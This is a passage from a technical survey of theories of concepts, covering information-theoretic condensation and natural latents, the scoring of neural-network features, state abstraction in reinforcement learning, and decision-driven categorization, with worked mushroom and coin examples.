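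This depends on visitors asking several questions at once. If every visitor asked just one, repetition would do no harm, and the desk could keep a separate notebook for each question.

### Scopes and scores

The formal theory represents the questions as *given variables*, X1 to Xn, whose values are the answers. An agent may not be able to observe these variables directly, and it may already believe in them for other reasons. The notebooks become latent variables, and each notebook's tags become the latent's *scope*, the set of given variables it helps to reconstruct. Λ(S) denotes the latent with scope S. Three given variables allow seven scopes, from {1} to {1, 2, 3}, and an agent can leave any of the latents empty. Here, a *filing* means a complete set of latents with their scopes.

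The one rule for a filing is that the latents whose scope includes a given variable must together be enough to reconstruct it. The latents may also contain information that isn't in the given variables, so an agent can posit something it could not have defined in its old terms.

The *simple score* of a filing for a set of questions Q is the total entropy of all the latents whose scope overlaps Q. This overstates the cost, because a clerk who fetches the notebook on fluid mechanics always fetches the one on differential equations too. The first can therefore take the second for granted. The *conditioned score* allows for this:

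C(Q) = Σ H(Λ(S) | all latents of wider scope),

where the sum runs over the scopes S that overlap Q, and a wider scope is one that contains all of S and something more. Neither score can be less than H(X_Q), the joint entropy of the answers, because the latents read are enough to reconstruct the answers. A filing is a *perfect condensation* if its conditioned score equals the joint entropy for every set of questions.

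Suppose a fair coin decides whether a three-word text is about animals or tools. Each word in an animal text is "cat" or "dog", and each word in a tool text is "hammer" or "saw", chosen with equal probability and independently of the other words. A word carries two bits, one for the topic and one private bit for the choice within the topic. Two words together carry three bits, and all three carry four. The table gives the number of bits read under four filings.

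| Question about | Joint entropy | Each word stored whole | One file for everything | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

If the words are stored whole, the clerk has to read four bits to answer a question about two of them, because he reads the topic twice. If the topic is filed once, under all three words, he reads only three bits, and this filing is perfect. In the last column, the latent for word 1 has to include the topic again, since otherwise the clerk couldn't reconstruct word 1 from the latents in its scope. He then reads one bit more than necessary for any question about word 1 and another word.

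Minimum description length scores the single file and the perfect filing equally, because both take four bits in total. For the same reason, it scored the ring and the artificial feature *white if and only if ringed* equally in the earlier bird example. But if colour and the ring are the given variables, an agent that has stored the artificial feature must read the whole record of 1.47 bits to find out whether a bird is ringed, while an agent that has stored the ring reads only 0.47 bits. Condensation therefore favours the ordinary feature, though only because the agent has questions about rings. An agent with questions about the artificial feature would do better to store that.

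### When a perfect condensation exists

The amount by which a filing exceeds the joint entropy has two parts. If Λ_Q stands for all the latents that the clerk reads to answer Q, then

C(Q) − H(X_Q) = [C(Q) − H(Λ_Q)] + H(Λ_Q | X_Q).

The first part measures how far the latents depend on one another in ways that the latents of wider scope don't account for. The second is the information in the latents that the answers don't contain. Neither can be negative, so a perfect condensation needs both to be zero for every set of questions. This comes down to two conditions:

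- One can work out each latent from any single given variable in its scope.
- The latents depend on one another only through those of wider scope.

Both hold in the three-word example. Any word reveals the topic, and once the topic is known the private bits are independent.

A perfect condensation leaves no choice about how much information goes into each latent. With three given variables, there are seven sets of questions and seven latents, so the required scores form seven equations in seven unknowns. Solving them gives the size of the latent that covers all three variables:

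H(X1) + H(X2) + H(X3) − H(X1,X2) − H(X1,X3) − H(X2,X3) + H(X1,X2,X3).

For the three words, this is 6 − 9 + 4 = 1 bit, which is the topic. In the XOR example from the last section, where X3 records whether two independent coin tosses X1 and X2 differ, each variable has one bit, each pair has two, and all three together also have two. The formula gives 3 − 6 + 2 = −1 bit, but a latent can't contain a negative amount of information. The formula computes *interaction information*, which can be negative. Demski gives this as the basic reason perfect condensation is sometimes impossible.

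If the agent stores the three variables separately, answering a question about all three requires reading three bits, although their joint entropy is two. The agent could instead file X1 under variables 1 and 3, file X2 under variables 2 and 3, and store nothing else. A question about all three then requires reading two bits, but so does a question about X3 alone, whose answer contains only one. With each filing, every other question requires reading only as many bits as its answer contains. Which filing is better depends on which questions are asked most often, whereas a perfect condensation is best for any question.

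The agent can't remove the excess by spreading it thinly over all the questions. Suppose the agent never reads more than ε bits beyond the minimum to answer a question. Anything filed under both X1 and X2 must then be recoverable from either one to within ε bits, and the last section showed that such a latent has at most 2ε bits. The same is true of the other pairs. Each variable therefore has at most 4ε bits in shared latents, and the three private latents contain at least 3 − 12ε bits in total. The agent must read all of these to answer a question about all three variables, and it can stay within ε of the two-bit minimum only if ε is at least 1/13. So however it files these variables, it must read at least 1/13 of a bit more than necessary for some question.

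Clusters are a more favourable case. Suppose an agent sees sets of points that always fall into four identically shaped clusters, arranged in two neighbouring pairs. It can file the shape under every point, the location of each pair under that pair's points, the centre of each cluster under that cluster's points, and whatever is left under the individual points. This filing is slightly imperfect because one point shows only roughly where the centre of its cluster is, but it does far better than a model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones. Such a model can reproduce the whole set without waste, but the agent has to read the entire sequence to answer a question about the last point alone.

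### Why two good filings agree

Eisenstat's main result, the *objectivity theorem*, concerns two agents who condense the same given variables. If both condensations are perfect, then for every scope S, the latents with scope S or wider in one determine those with scope S or wider in the other.

This follows from the theorem that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Let R be everything that Alice files under both X1 and X2, and let M be everything that Bob files under both. Alice's condensation is perfect, so one can work out R from either X1 or X2 alone, which makes R a redundant latent. Bob's condensation is perfect too, so once M is known, the rest of what he files under X1 is independent of the rest of what he files under X2. M is therefore a mediator between X1 and X2, so it determines R.

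The argument extends to wider scopes by adding one variable at a time. By the previous step, the latents Bob files under both X1 and X2 determine whatever Alice files under X1, X2 and X3. His latents for X3 also determine it, because they determine X3. These two groups are independent given the latents they share, which are the ones Bob files under all three variables. By the same theorem, those shared latents determine Alice's. Exchanging Alice and Bob gives the other direction.

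The theorem has to include the wider scopes because individual latents can differ. Suppose Alice and Bob both file the topic under all three words. For word 1, Alice's private bit separates "cat" and "hammer" from "dog" and "saw", while Bob's separates "cat" and "saw" from "dog" and "hammer". Both filings are perfect, but the two private bits are independent, though given the topic, each determines the other. Two agents can therefore agree on all the information about a word and still divide it differently between the topic and what remains. But they must match exactly on the topic itself, because it has no wider scope above it.

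When the condensations are only approximate, the errors add up. Suppose neither agent needs more than ε bits above the minimum to answer any set of questions. For a scope of k variables, the argument above uses k steps in which someone recovers Alice's latents from a single variable, and k − 1 steps that rely on independence in Bob's filing. Each step adds at most ε bits, so the remaining uncertainty about Alice's latents, given Bob's, is at most (2k − 1)ε. If ε is 0.01, this bound is 0.05 bits for three variables, which would make very little difference to a translation, and about 20 bits for a thousand variables.

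### Latents that take many observations to recover

A scope with a thousand variables also tends to break the condition that any single variable is enough to recover the latent. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of heads, and the given variables are its flips. The agent files the bias under all the flips. The bias takes 1 bit and, once it is known, each flip takes 0.47 bits, so answering a question about one flip requires reading 1.47 bits, although the answer contains only 1 bit. A question about a hundred flips requires about 48 bits, compared with 100 bits if the agent stores the flips separately. The excess over the information in the answer is the uncertainty about the bias that remains after seeing the flips in question, which is less than 0.01 bits after ten flips.

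*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) proposes *almost perfect condensation* as a definition for such cases. It limits the number of latents and requires different parts of the filing to be approximately independent given the latents they share. It must also be possible to recover each latent approximately from any sufficiently large group of given variables in its scope, though not necessarily from a single variable. The proof of agreement then uses groups of variables instead of single ones, so the number of steps now depends on the number of latents rather than the size of the scopes.

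How strongly the two filings agree depends on how much the scopes within each filing differ. Eisenstat calls a filing *well-separated* if any two of its scopes differ by enough variables. If both filings are well-separated, their latents should match one to one. If only one is, each of its latents corresponds to a group of latents in the other. If neither is, each latent in one filing is still approximately determined by a small set of latents in the other.

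Eisenstat's example uses a bag of dice, each with an unknown bias. Each given variable is the sum of rolls of two dice, and each die takes part in many of the sums. The agent files a die's bias under every sum that involves it and files the remaining information about each sum separately. This is an almost perfect condensation if there are enough rolls and no two dice take part in nearly the same sums. Eisenstat calls the example artificial and would like more natural ones.

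Pictures are harder because the number of variables is a poor guide to what one can recover from them. If the given variables are the colours at different points of a scene, one can learn less about the shape of a tree from a hundred neighbouring points than from a hundred scattered ones. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a condition on how well the points cover the region. This condition raises another difficulty if the scene has latents for both the tree and its individual branches. Recovering the tree's shape may require at least one point from each large branch, but the proof of agreement works by setting aside the points that a branch affects. The two requirements are compatible if branches are much smaller than the tree, but they conflict when the sizes are close.

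A random walk shows what can happen without such a difference in scale. A walker starts at zero and moves one unit left or right at each step. Alice can file the position at the halfway point under the whole walk, then file the midpoint of each half under that half, and so on down. Bob can do the same with different cutting points. Both filings satisfy the independence condition exactly, because the walk before any point is independent of the walk after it, given the position at that point. But if Alice cuts at step 500 and Bob at step 520, the two positions typically differ by four or five units, so neither determines the other. A few of Bob's latents together, some of them from slightly lower levels, still give a good estimate of one of Alice's. Eisenstat asks whether a closer relation is possible here, and what the theorem implies for models of magnets near the temperature at which they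 lose their magnetism, where physicists already use large-scale averages that resemble latents.

The conditions for almost perfect condensation don't include how much information it takes to answer questions, and Eisenstat lists the connection between the two as an open problem. Later work in 2026 partly solves it. If a filing's conditioned score is close to the joint entropy for every set of questions, the recovery and independence conditions both hold. The converse needs a stronger recovery condition, because the original one allows small questions to require a lot of information, as the question about a single coin flip did.

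### From natural latents to condensations and back

The natural latents of Wentworth and Lorell must satisfy mediation and redundancy, and both conditions have already appeared in the proof of agreement. Results from March 2026 make the relationship between the theories exact. Given a natural latent Λ over a set of variables, file Λ under all of them, file each variable under itself, and leave everything else empty. The excess cost of a set of questions Q is then

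[Σ H(Xi | Λ) − H(X_Q | Λ)] + H(Λ | X_Q),

where the sum runs over the variables in Q. The first part is the mediation error for those variables, and the second is at most the redundancy error. If neither error is more than ε bits, no question costs more than 2ε bits too much. An exact natural latent thus gives a perfect condensation, with one shared latent and a private remainder for each variable.

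Conversely, a condensation can yield many natural latents. For any group of given variables, we can collect all the latents that are relevant to more than one of them. This collection approximately mediates between the variables and satisfies the weaker form of redundancy from the last section, which allows for only one missing variable at a time.

The ordinary, stronger form also requires that nearly everything the chosen variables share be in latents whose scope includes all of them. Suppose words 1 and 2 in the three-word text are either both capitalized or both in lower case, with equal probability, and word 3 is always in lower case. A perfect condensation files the topic under all three words and the capitalization under the first two. No single latent is an exact natural latent for all three words, because the topic doesn't explain why the first two match in capitalization, and the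 capitalization can't be recovered from word 3. The topic and the capitalization together are only a weak natural latent, because any two words are enough to recover both. They are a natural latent in the full sense for words 1 and 2 alone, and the topic is one for words 1 and 3.

The agreement theorem for exact natural latents is therefore a special case of the one for condensations. Condensation adds a way to handle variables that share different information with different neighbours, without deciding in advance which group to consider. It doesn't help when the variables are connected only by synergy, as in the XOR example, which has neither a natural latent nor a good condensation.

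### Scoring the features of a neural network

Demski suggests two uses for the theory in machine learning. Researchers could treat a neural network's internal activity as the given variables and condense it into features that people can interpret, or they could design networks whose internal organization resembles a condensation.

Experiments in April 2026 used the score to compare methods of finding concepts in language models, which is close to the first idea. One method, a *sparse autoencoder*, represents a network's activity with a large set of features, of which only a few are active at any time. Another, *principal component analysis*, finds the directions in which the activity varies most. Random directions served as a control. Each feature became a yes-or-no latent that was "on" when its activity was above some threshold, and its scope was the set of words in the input with which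 it had mutual information. The filing also stored every word under its own scope, so it always satisfied the reconstruction rule. The features improved the score only if they saved more bits than they added.

The first test used sequences of eight tokens with a known structure. Seven yes-or-no facts, each true 15% of the time, affected the tokens. One fact affected all eight, two affected four each, and four affected neighbouring pairs. The sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the improvement that the correct filing would give, and did best with a threshold that turned each feature on 15% of the time. The other two methods did much worse. On the first eight words of children's stories, the methods ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller. The autoencoder's top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", which is informative about every position.

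The ranking of the methods changed in a third test. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, read five random words followed by a repetition of the first. The concept to find was which word had been repeated, and its scope was the first and sixth positions. There were 50 possible words, so identifying the repeated one takes 5.6 bits. Each method could use four yes-or-no features. The autoencoder's best features each picked out a single word and were on about 2% of the time, so four of them together carry only about 0.6 bits. The features from principal component analysis were each on for about 20% of the words, and four such features can carry up to 2.9 bits. Principal component analysis did much better, but its lead shrank when there were only eight possible words.

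An autoencoder with 50 features might have done better, but it would still have split one concept into 50 pieces with the same scope. So sparse autoencoders suit concepts that are rarely present, while principal component analysis can also capture part of a choice among many alternatives. The autoencoder's features had at least as much mutual information with the words as the principal components did, which suggests that a better score doesn't just reflect more mutual information.

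The choice of scope made a difference too. Mutual information gives the correct scope, but defining a feature's scope by the predictions the network uses it for can give the wrong one. In the three-word text, a network that reads from left to right can't use the topic to predict word 1, because it hasn't seen any words yet. This definition would therefore file the topic under words 2 and 3 only, which is the wasteful filing in the last column of the table.

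These experiments modestly support using the score to compare features. They are weaker evidence about concepts, because they never tested whether two filings that score well contain the same concepts. One could test this by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing their features and scopes. The orderings held up under many changes to the procedure, but the size of the differences depended on how much weight each set of questions had. On random passages from the web, none of the methods found anything worth sharing between word positions, probably because a passage that starts at an arbitrary point has no fixed structure. Phrases or clauses might make better given variables than positions do.

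### Costs that the score leaves out

Although enthusiastic about the theory, Demski doubts that it is a good model of cognition. One reason is that it takes into account how much an agent reads but not how much it computes. The question of whether the billionth digit of pi is even has zero entropy, since the answer follows from the definition of pi, so in the theory a clerk can answer it without any notebook. A real agent would need to do a long calculation or keep a record of the result. The theory has no place for concepts that are useful because they save computation, and many mathematical concepts may be of this kind.

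Demski also finds the retrieval rule artificial. A clerk has to fetch every notebook with a relevant tag, even if some are unnecessary. This accounts for part of the failure in the XOR example. If the three variables are in separate notebooks, a clerk who was asked about all three and could skip notebooks would fetch two and work out the third variable, reading only two bits. Every question would then require reading exactly as many bits as its joint entropy.

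But letting clerks choose what to fetch makes the theory trivial. The desk could prepare a separate, fully compressed answer to every possible set of questions, and the clerk would fetch only that. The desk would then have no reason to share information between answers, and so no use for concepts. Demski proposes to penalize storage as well as retrieval. In the three-word example, separate answers to all seven sets of questions take 19 bits of storage, while the perfect condensation takes four and requires no more reading. Minimizing storage alone would lead the desk to compress everything together, while minimizing retrieval alone would lead it to store each answer separately. Demski hopes that a theory of abstraction lies between these extremes. The repair seems promising, but the proof of agreement relies on the original retrieval rule, and nobody has yet shown that two desks would agree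 under the new one.

A smaller problem is that a record written in binary cannot be a fraction of a bit long. Entropy is an average, and a code can approach it closely only by encoding many things together. If a coin comes up heads 99.999% of the time, a flip has an entropy of about 0.0002 bits, but a clerk who keeps a separate record of that flip must still write a 0 or a 1. This matters for the version of condensation that uses Kolmogorov complexity and actual strings, because knowing the coin's bias saves nothing on a single flip. Making each given variable a long run of flips solves the problem but requires deciding how to group them. Another proposal is to use an alphabet in which a symbol of probability p counts as −log₂ p bits long, so that each flip can have its own short record.

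Condensation also gives no method for finding a good filing. With 20 given variables there are 1,048,575 possible scopes, and a latent with any of them could contain almost anything. The experiments avoided this search by taking candidate concepts from other methods and using the score only to judge the results.

Finally, someone has to supply the given variables. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and wants to explain how agents can share concepts without supposing that there is one correct way to represent the world. Yet once the given variables are fixed, a perfect condensation is essentially unique, so the only freedom is in choosing those variables. Two agents who choose the same variables and condense them well will share concepts, but the theory doesn't explain why an agent should choose "ringed" as a variable rather than "white if and only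 if ringed".

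## Concepts as the distinctions that decisions need

Condensation takes an agent's questions as given and uses them as a stand-in for the agent's purposes. Other theories start from the purposes. If an agent would do better by treating two things differently, it has a reason to distinguish them. On this view, a good concept keeps the differences that matter for the agent's decisions and drops the rest.

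In *Conceptualization for intended action*, Kaipainen, Hautamäki and Parthemore (2023) compare concepts to handles that let an agent direct one action at many similar objects. They argue that agents acquire the dimensions of their similarity spaces by trial and error, keeping the distinctions that prove useful. Their model is mostly informal, but simple decision problems can make the idea precise.

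### Four mushrooms

Suppose an agent finds one of four equally likely kinds of mushroom and can either use it or leave it. Leaving it always has a utility of 0. The utility of using it depends on whether the agent is looking for food or cloth dye.

| Mushroom | Eating it | Dyeing with it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | −2 |
| Third | −8 | 2 |
| Fourth | −6 | −2 |

An agent that recognizes all four kinds of mushroom eats the first two and leaves the others, earning (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25 on average. An agent that can only tell {first, second} from {third, fourth} earns the same with one bit of information instead of two. But if an agent's categories are {first, third} and {second, fourth}, eating yields an average of −2 in one category and −2.5 in the other, so it leaves every mushroom and earns 0, the same as an agent with no categories.

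Both sortings are accurate, and both divide the mushrooms evenly. The first is better only because of what the agent wants to do. When the task is dyeing, the agent earns 1 on average with the second sorting and nothing with the first.

### State abstraction

Most choices also affect what an agent can do later. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, usually represents such problems as *Markov decision processes*. These specify the possible states and actions and, for each action in each state, the reward and the probability of each next state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1.

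A *state abstraction* is a function that maps each state to an abstract state, so that the agent treats all the states mapped to the same abstract state as one. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of someone walking down an empty hallway to the exit, who can ignore how far they are from the side walls. All the positions at the same distance from the exit can then be one abstract state.

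The strictest standard for merging states is *bisimulation*. Two states s1 and s2 may share a group only if, for every action a,

- they give the same reward, R(s1, a) = R(s2, a);
- they have the same total probability of leading to each group of states.

The second condition refers to groups, so the agent may ignore differences between next states that are in the same group. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a room with dirty dishes, where a bisimulation can keep the location and dirtiness of each dish but leave out the wallpaper.

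Looser standards allow more merging. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarizes a hierarchy of five standards that they had published in 2006. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an *action value* is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes an action now and follows a given policy afterwards.

| Merge states only if they have the same | Is the best plan in the abstract problem also best in the original? |
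|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | Yes |
| Action values under every policy | Yes |
| Action values under the best policy | Yes |
| Best action, with the same value | Yes |
| Best action | Not always |

Suppose one mushroom gives a reward of 4 immediately and another gives 1 now and 3 tomorrow. Without discounting, the two have the same action values, so the third standard allows the agent to merge them, but bisimulation keeps them separate because their immediate rewards differ.

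The last standard preserves the best action in each merged state, but it can lose the values that the agent needs for an earlier choice. Suppose the agent merges the first and second mushrooms into a category, *edible*, because eating is the best action for both. If both are equally common, the agent's model gives an edible mushroom a value of 2.5. The agent then reaches a fork where one path leads to a berry worth 2 and the other to a patch that contains only the second kind of mushroom. Its model predicts an edible mushroom at the patch, so it goes there expecting 2.5 and gets 1.

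The merged states can still express a good policy, which is to take the berry at the fork and eat anything edible. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* measures an abstraction's value loss by the best policy its states can express, so it gives this kind of abstraction a loss of zero. Good behaviour requires that such a policy exist, but its existence doesn't guarantee that an agent planning with those states will find it.

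### Merging states that are only nearly alike

Exact matches are rare outside simple examples. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, worked out how much an agent can lose by merging states that are merely similar. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best action values of merged states differ by at most ε, the agent's plan falls short of the best possible by at most

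2ε / (1 − γ)².

With γ at 0.9, this is 200ε. No policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) = 10 in total, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.05. The corresponding bound for merging states with similar rewards and transitions is

2ε[1 + γ(N − 1)] / (1 − γ)³,

where N is the number of original states. With 100 states, ε would have to be below about 0.00006. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) gives a bound that depends on the number of abstract states instead, which helps when the agent has merged many states into a few.

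These are worst cases, and the actual loss is often much smaller, because a difference in value matters only if it changes a choice. The values of eating the first and second mushrooms differ by 3, but merging the two mushrooms causes no loss when the only decision is whether to eat the mushroom at hand.

A more serious difficulty is that an agent often can't tell which states have the same action values until it has solved the problem, and by then it no longer needs the abstraction. Abel and colleagues give this as a reason to use approximate standards, which require less knowledge. Finding the smallest suitable abstraction is also computationally intractable in general, according to a result by Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour cited in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*.

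### Putting a price on information

So far, the agent has dropped only the distinctions it could do without. An agent with limited capacity may also have to drop useful ones. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, model this by charging the agent for information. If W is the state of the world, A is the action and U is the payoff, the agent chooses the policy that maximizes

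E[U(W, A)] − (1/β) I(W;A).

The mutual information I(W;A) measures how much the agent's actions depend on the state. It is zero if the agent behaves the same way in every state, and it increases as the agent makes finer distinctions. The price of a bit is 1/β, so a high β means that information is cheap. (The information bottleneck, which appeared earlier in connection with colour words, makes a similar trade-off, but it rewards accuracy about a chosen variable instead of payoff.)

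The best policy has the form

p(a|w) ∝ p(a) × 2^(βU(w, a)),

where p(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall. In each state, the agent starts from its general habits and shifts towards the actions that pay well there. The shift is larger when information is cheap. The table shows the results for eating mushrooms.

| Price of a bit | β | Chance of eating first, second, third, fourth | Bits used | Average payoff before the charge |
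|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 51%, 27%, 2%, 3% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 90%, 53%, 0.2%, 0.9% | 0.55 | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 100%, 97%, 0%, 0% | 0.95 | 1.24 |

When each bit of information subtracts more than about 3.3 from the agent's utility, the agent leaves every mushroom, and the four kinds form a single category. It starts to eat some of them when the average of 2^(βU) over the four kinds exceeds 1. As the deduction per bit shrinks further, the agent comes closer to sorting the mushrooms into {first, second} and {third, fourth}. It never uses a second full bit to tell all four kinds apart, because that would not improve its choices.

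When more actions are available, several levels of category can appear in turn. Genewein and colleagues simulated a shop that sees what a customer has bought and recommends something else. The ideal recommendation for each purchase, such as a laptop sleeve for someone who bought a laptop, has a utility of 3. Recommending the best-selling item in the right category, such as computers, has a utility of 2.2, and the best-seller in a broader category, such as electronics, has a utility of 1.6. As β rises, the system moves in fairly sharp steps from treating all customers alike to distinguishing the broad categories, then the narrower ones, and finally individual purchases. Because the levels were built into the utilities, the simulation shows how an agent can find such a hierarchy but doesn't explain why the world would contain one.

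In another simulation, Genewein and colleagues penalize information processing in perception as well as in action. An animal meets others of three small, three medium and three large sizes. It can hunt the small and medium ones but has to flee from the large ones, and it has specialized ways of hunting particular small animals. When the penalty is small, the best perceptual system distinguishes the small animals from one another but puts all medium animals in one category and all large ones in another. Sizes 8 and 10 differ by as much as sizes 10 and 12, but the system separates only the first pair, because only those two sizes call for different actions.

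When the animal can process less information in choosing an action, it stops distinguishing small animals from medium ones, because it can no longer hunt them differently. It is left with two categories, predator and prey. Genewein and colleagues gave another animal a sensor that reports size with some random error. When information was easy to process, this animal did worse than the first, even though its sensor carried the same number of bits, because the sensor used some of its capacity to record differences in size that the animal couldn't use.

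### Small concepts and good choices

Abel (2019), in *Concepts in Bounded Rationality*, treats this trade-off as a general account of what makes concepts rational. Abel argues that an agent with limited time and memory needs concepts that are few enough to make learning and planning easy but good enough to support effective decisions. An agent that merged the whole world into a single state would have nothing to learn, but it couldn't act well. Abel measures how well concepts support decisions by value loss, the difference in value between the best possible policy and the best one the agent can express with its concepts.

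An agent with fewer concepts can learn from less experience. In Abel's example, a hallway has 23 positions and four possible actions, and better concepts reduce the positions to eight. If every action has a definite result, the original description has 23 × 4 = 92 combinations of position and action, each with 23 possible results, so the agent has 23⁹² possible rules to consider. With eight positions, it has 8³². By a standard bound from learning theory, with 23 positions about 5,800 independent examples are enough to be 95% confident of finding a rule that is right 95% of the time, and with eight positions about 1,400 are enough. (Abel's own figures show a smaller reduction because they undercount the possible rules.) Real experiences are not independent, as Abel acknowledges, but having fewer rules to rule out helps whatever the exact numbers are.

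Concepts also make planning easier. A commuter can compare whole routes by thinking in terms of walking, doors and trains. Planning every muscle movement would exceed the commuter's memory long before the plan covered the whole trip.

Abel argues that no set of concepts of limited size is best in every environment, because any part of the set that helps only in other environments takes up room that the agent could use for finer distinctions in its own environment. This assumes that finer distinctions would still be useful there, which the mushroom example shows isn't always true. But the example also supports Abel's conclusion, since the best one-bit sorting for eating is useless for dyeing.

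Abel's account has a parameter β that sets how much weight to give to good decisions relative to having few concepts, and Abel knows of no general way to choose it. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proposes a rule for adjusting it during learning. The proposal rests on a bound for how wrong the agent can be about the value of any state:

error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

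The learning error comes from not having solved the simplified problem yet, and the abstraction error comes from the simplification itself. At first the learning error is larger, so the agent should keep practising with coarse concepts. Once the learning error has fallen to the level of the abstraction error, more practice can do little good, so the agent should refine its concepts. The rule therefore starts with a low β and raises it in stages.

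Rosas also allows the agent to merge actions that play the same role in different states. A walker standing on its left leg moves the right one forward, and when standing on its right leg it moves the left one. The commands differ, but both advance the free leg. Bisimulation of states can't express this equivalence, because it compares each action only with the same action in other states. *MDP homomorphisms* can, but like bisimulation they require exact matches.

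The table gives the share of the original state-action pairs that each method kept in three small simulated tasks. For the adaptive method, the share is measured at the first stage that allowed optimal performance.

| Task | Bisimulation | MDP homomorphism | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through four rooms | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Picking up and delivering taxi passengers | 100% | 33% | 16% |
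| Fetching a key and opening a door | 100% | 20% | 13% |

The adaptive figures are effective numbers, calculated as 2 to the power of the information kept. These can be smaller than a plain count of groups, so some of the gap may come from the measure. But bisimulation, an exact standard, could merge nothing in any of these tasks, which shows that exact standards may achieve little even in a toy world.

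In another task, the agent had to keep a ring of computers running, where a machine was more likely to fail if its neighbours were down. As the ring grew, the agent needed a smaller share of the original information to perform near-optimally. Its abstract states were most informative about local patterns of failure, such as which combinations of three neighbouring machines were down, although nobody had told it to use these patterns. Rosas tested only small problems whose rules the planner already knew, so we don't yet know how well the method works for an agent that must also learn the rules.

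### Concepts for intervening

An agent that wants to change something needs to know the effects of its actions, and a distinction that is useful for prediction may be useless for this. Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt addressed the problem in 2015 with *causal feature learning*. Let X be a detailed variable, such as the pixels of an image, and Y an outcome of interest. Two values of X belong to the same predictive group if observing either gives the same probabilities for Y:

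P(Y | x1) = P(Y | x2).

They belong to the same causal group if bringing about either would give the same probabilities:

P(Y | do(x1)) = P(Y | do(x2)).

Here do(x) means that someone sets X to x.

Suppose a barometer needle has 100 possible positions, and low readings predict rain while high readings predict dry weather. The positions then form two predictive groups. But moving the needle by hand has no effect on the weather, so all 100 positions form one causal group. Chalupka and colleagues proved that, apart from rare coincidences, every causal group consists of one or more whole predictive groups. A learner can therefore find the predictive groups by watching and then experiment on one member of each, which for the barometer takes two experiments instead of 100.

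David Kinney and David Watson objected in 2020 that this method can draw the wrong distinctions for an agent with goals. It separates two fertilizers if one gives a good harvest 80% of the time and the other 81%, even if a farmer has no reason to care about the difference. It also merges two fertilizers that have the same effect on the harvest, even if one costs ten times as much. Their version groups interventions by expected utility, so the categories depend on what the agent values as well as what causes what.

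### Categories from limited experience

Economists have also studied how a lack of data can give an agent reason to use coarse categories. In Erik Mohlin's 2014 model, a person predicts an unknown quantity by averaging past cases from the same category. The cases in a narrow category are more relevant to the prediction, but there are fewer of them to average.

The first two mushrooms can illustrate this if the payoffs of 4 and 1 are only averages and individual mushrooms vary, with a standard deviation of 6. Suppose the agent has eaten n of each kind. If it keeps them separate, its estimate of each average has an expected squared error of 36/n. If it merges them, random variation contributes only 36/(2n), because the agent has twice as many cases. But the merged average is 1.5 away from the true value for each kind, which adds 1.5² = 2.25. The two errors are equal when

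36/n = 36/(2n) + 2.25,

which gives n = 8. With fewer than eight mushrooms of each kind, the agent predicts better by ignoring a real difference between them, and with more than eight it should separate them. Mohlin's general results follow the same pattern. The best categories are broader when outcomes are more variable, and narrower when the person has more data or when the underlying averages differ more.

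Roland Fryer and Matthew Jackson had used a related idea in 2008 to explain some forms of discrimination. In their model, people have a limited number of categories and choose them so that the things in each are as similar as possible. Suppose an employer with room for three categories has met 90 workers from a majority group and 10 from a minority, and half of each group is skilled. That makes four kinds of worker, so the employer has to merge two of them. If group and skill count equally and we measure variation by squared distance, merging two kinds with m and n members adds mn/(m + n) to the variation within categories. Merging the skilled and unskilled majority workers adds 22.5, and merging the skilled workers of both groups adds 4.5. Merging all the minority workers adds only 2.5, so the employer does that and judges them by their average skill.

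The employer in this example discriminates without hostility, but also makes poor use of the three categories. If only skill affects the work, the two categories *skilled* and *unskilled* would be enough for every hiring decision. Merging categories by similarity does not serve the employer's decisions, because the measure of similarity gives weight to group membership.

### Tasks that agents set themselves

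In all these models, someone other than the agent supplies the task. In 2025, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, outlined a design called OaK (for "options and knowledge") in which the agent also sets tasks for itself. The agent first constructs features from its experience, such as a door being open. It then sets itself the subtask of reaching a state with that feature without losing too much of its ordinary reward on the way. By solving the subtask, it learns how to open the door and what usually happens when it does, so it can plan in larger steps than single movements.

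The agent keeps the features that turn out to be useful in planning and builds new ones from them. This could explain how concepts accumulate. For example, the concept of an open door might later help the agent form the concept of a locked one. The design is so far more a research programme than a tested theory. It depends on neural networks that can keep learning indefinitely without forgetting what they have learned, and Sutton acknowledged that existing methods don't do this reliably.

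### When the task changes

The main objection to tuning concepts to decisions is that concepts tuned to one decision may be useless for the next. An agent that has sorted mushrooms only into {first, second} and {third, fourth} earns nothing when it starts dyeing cloth. It can't work out the better sorting from its memories, because it recorded each mushroom's category but not its kind.

One reply is that agents should choose concepts for a family of tasks, not for a single one. The food sorting is worth an average of 1.25 when the agent chooses food, and the dye sorting is worth an average of 1 when it dyes cloth, so an agent limited to one bit should keep the food sorting unless it dyes cloth more than five-ninths of the time. With two bits, it can keep both distinctions, which together identify all four kinds. In general, concepts that support the best choice in every task must make every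 distinction that any of the tasks requires.

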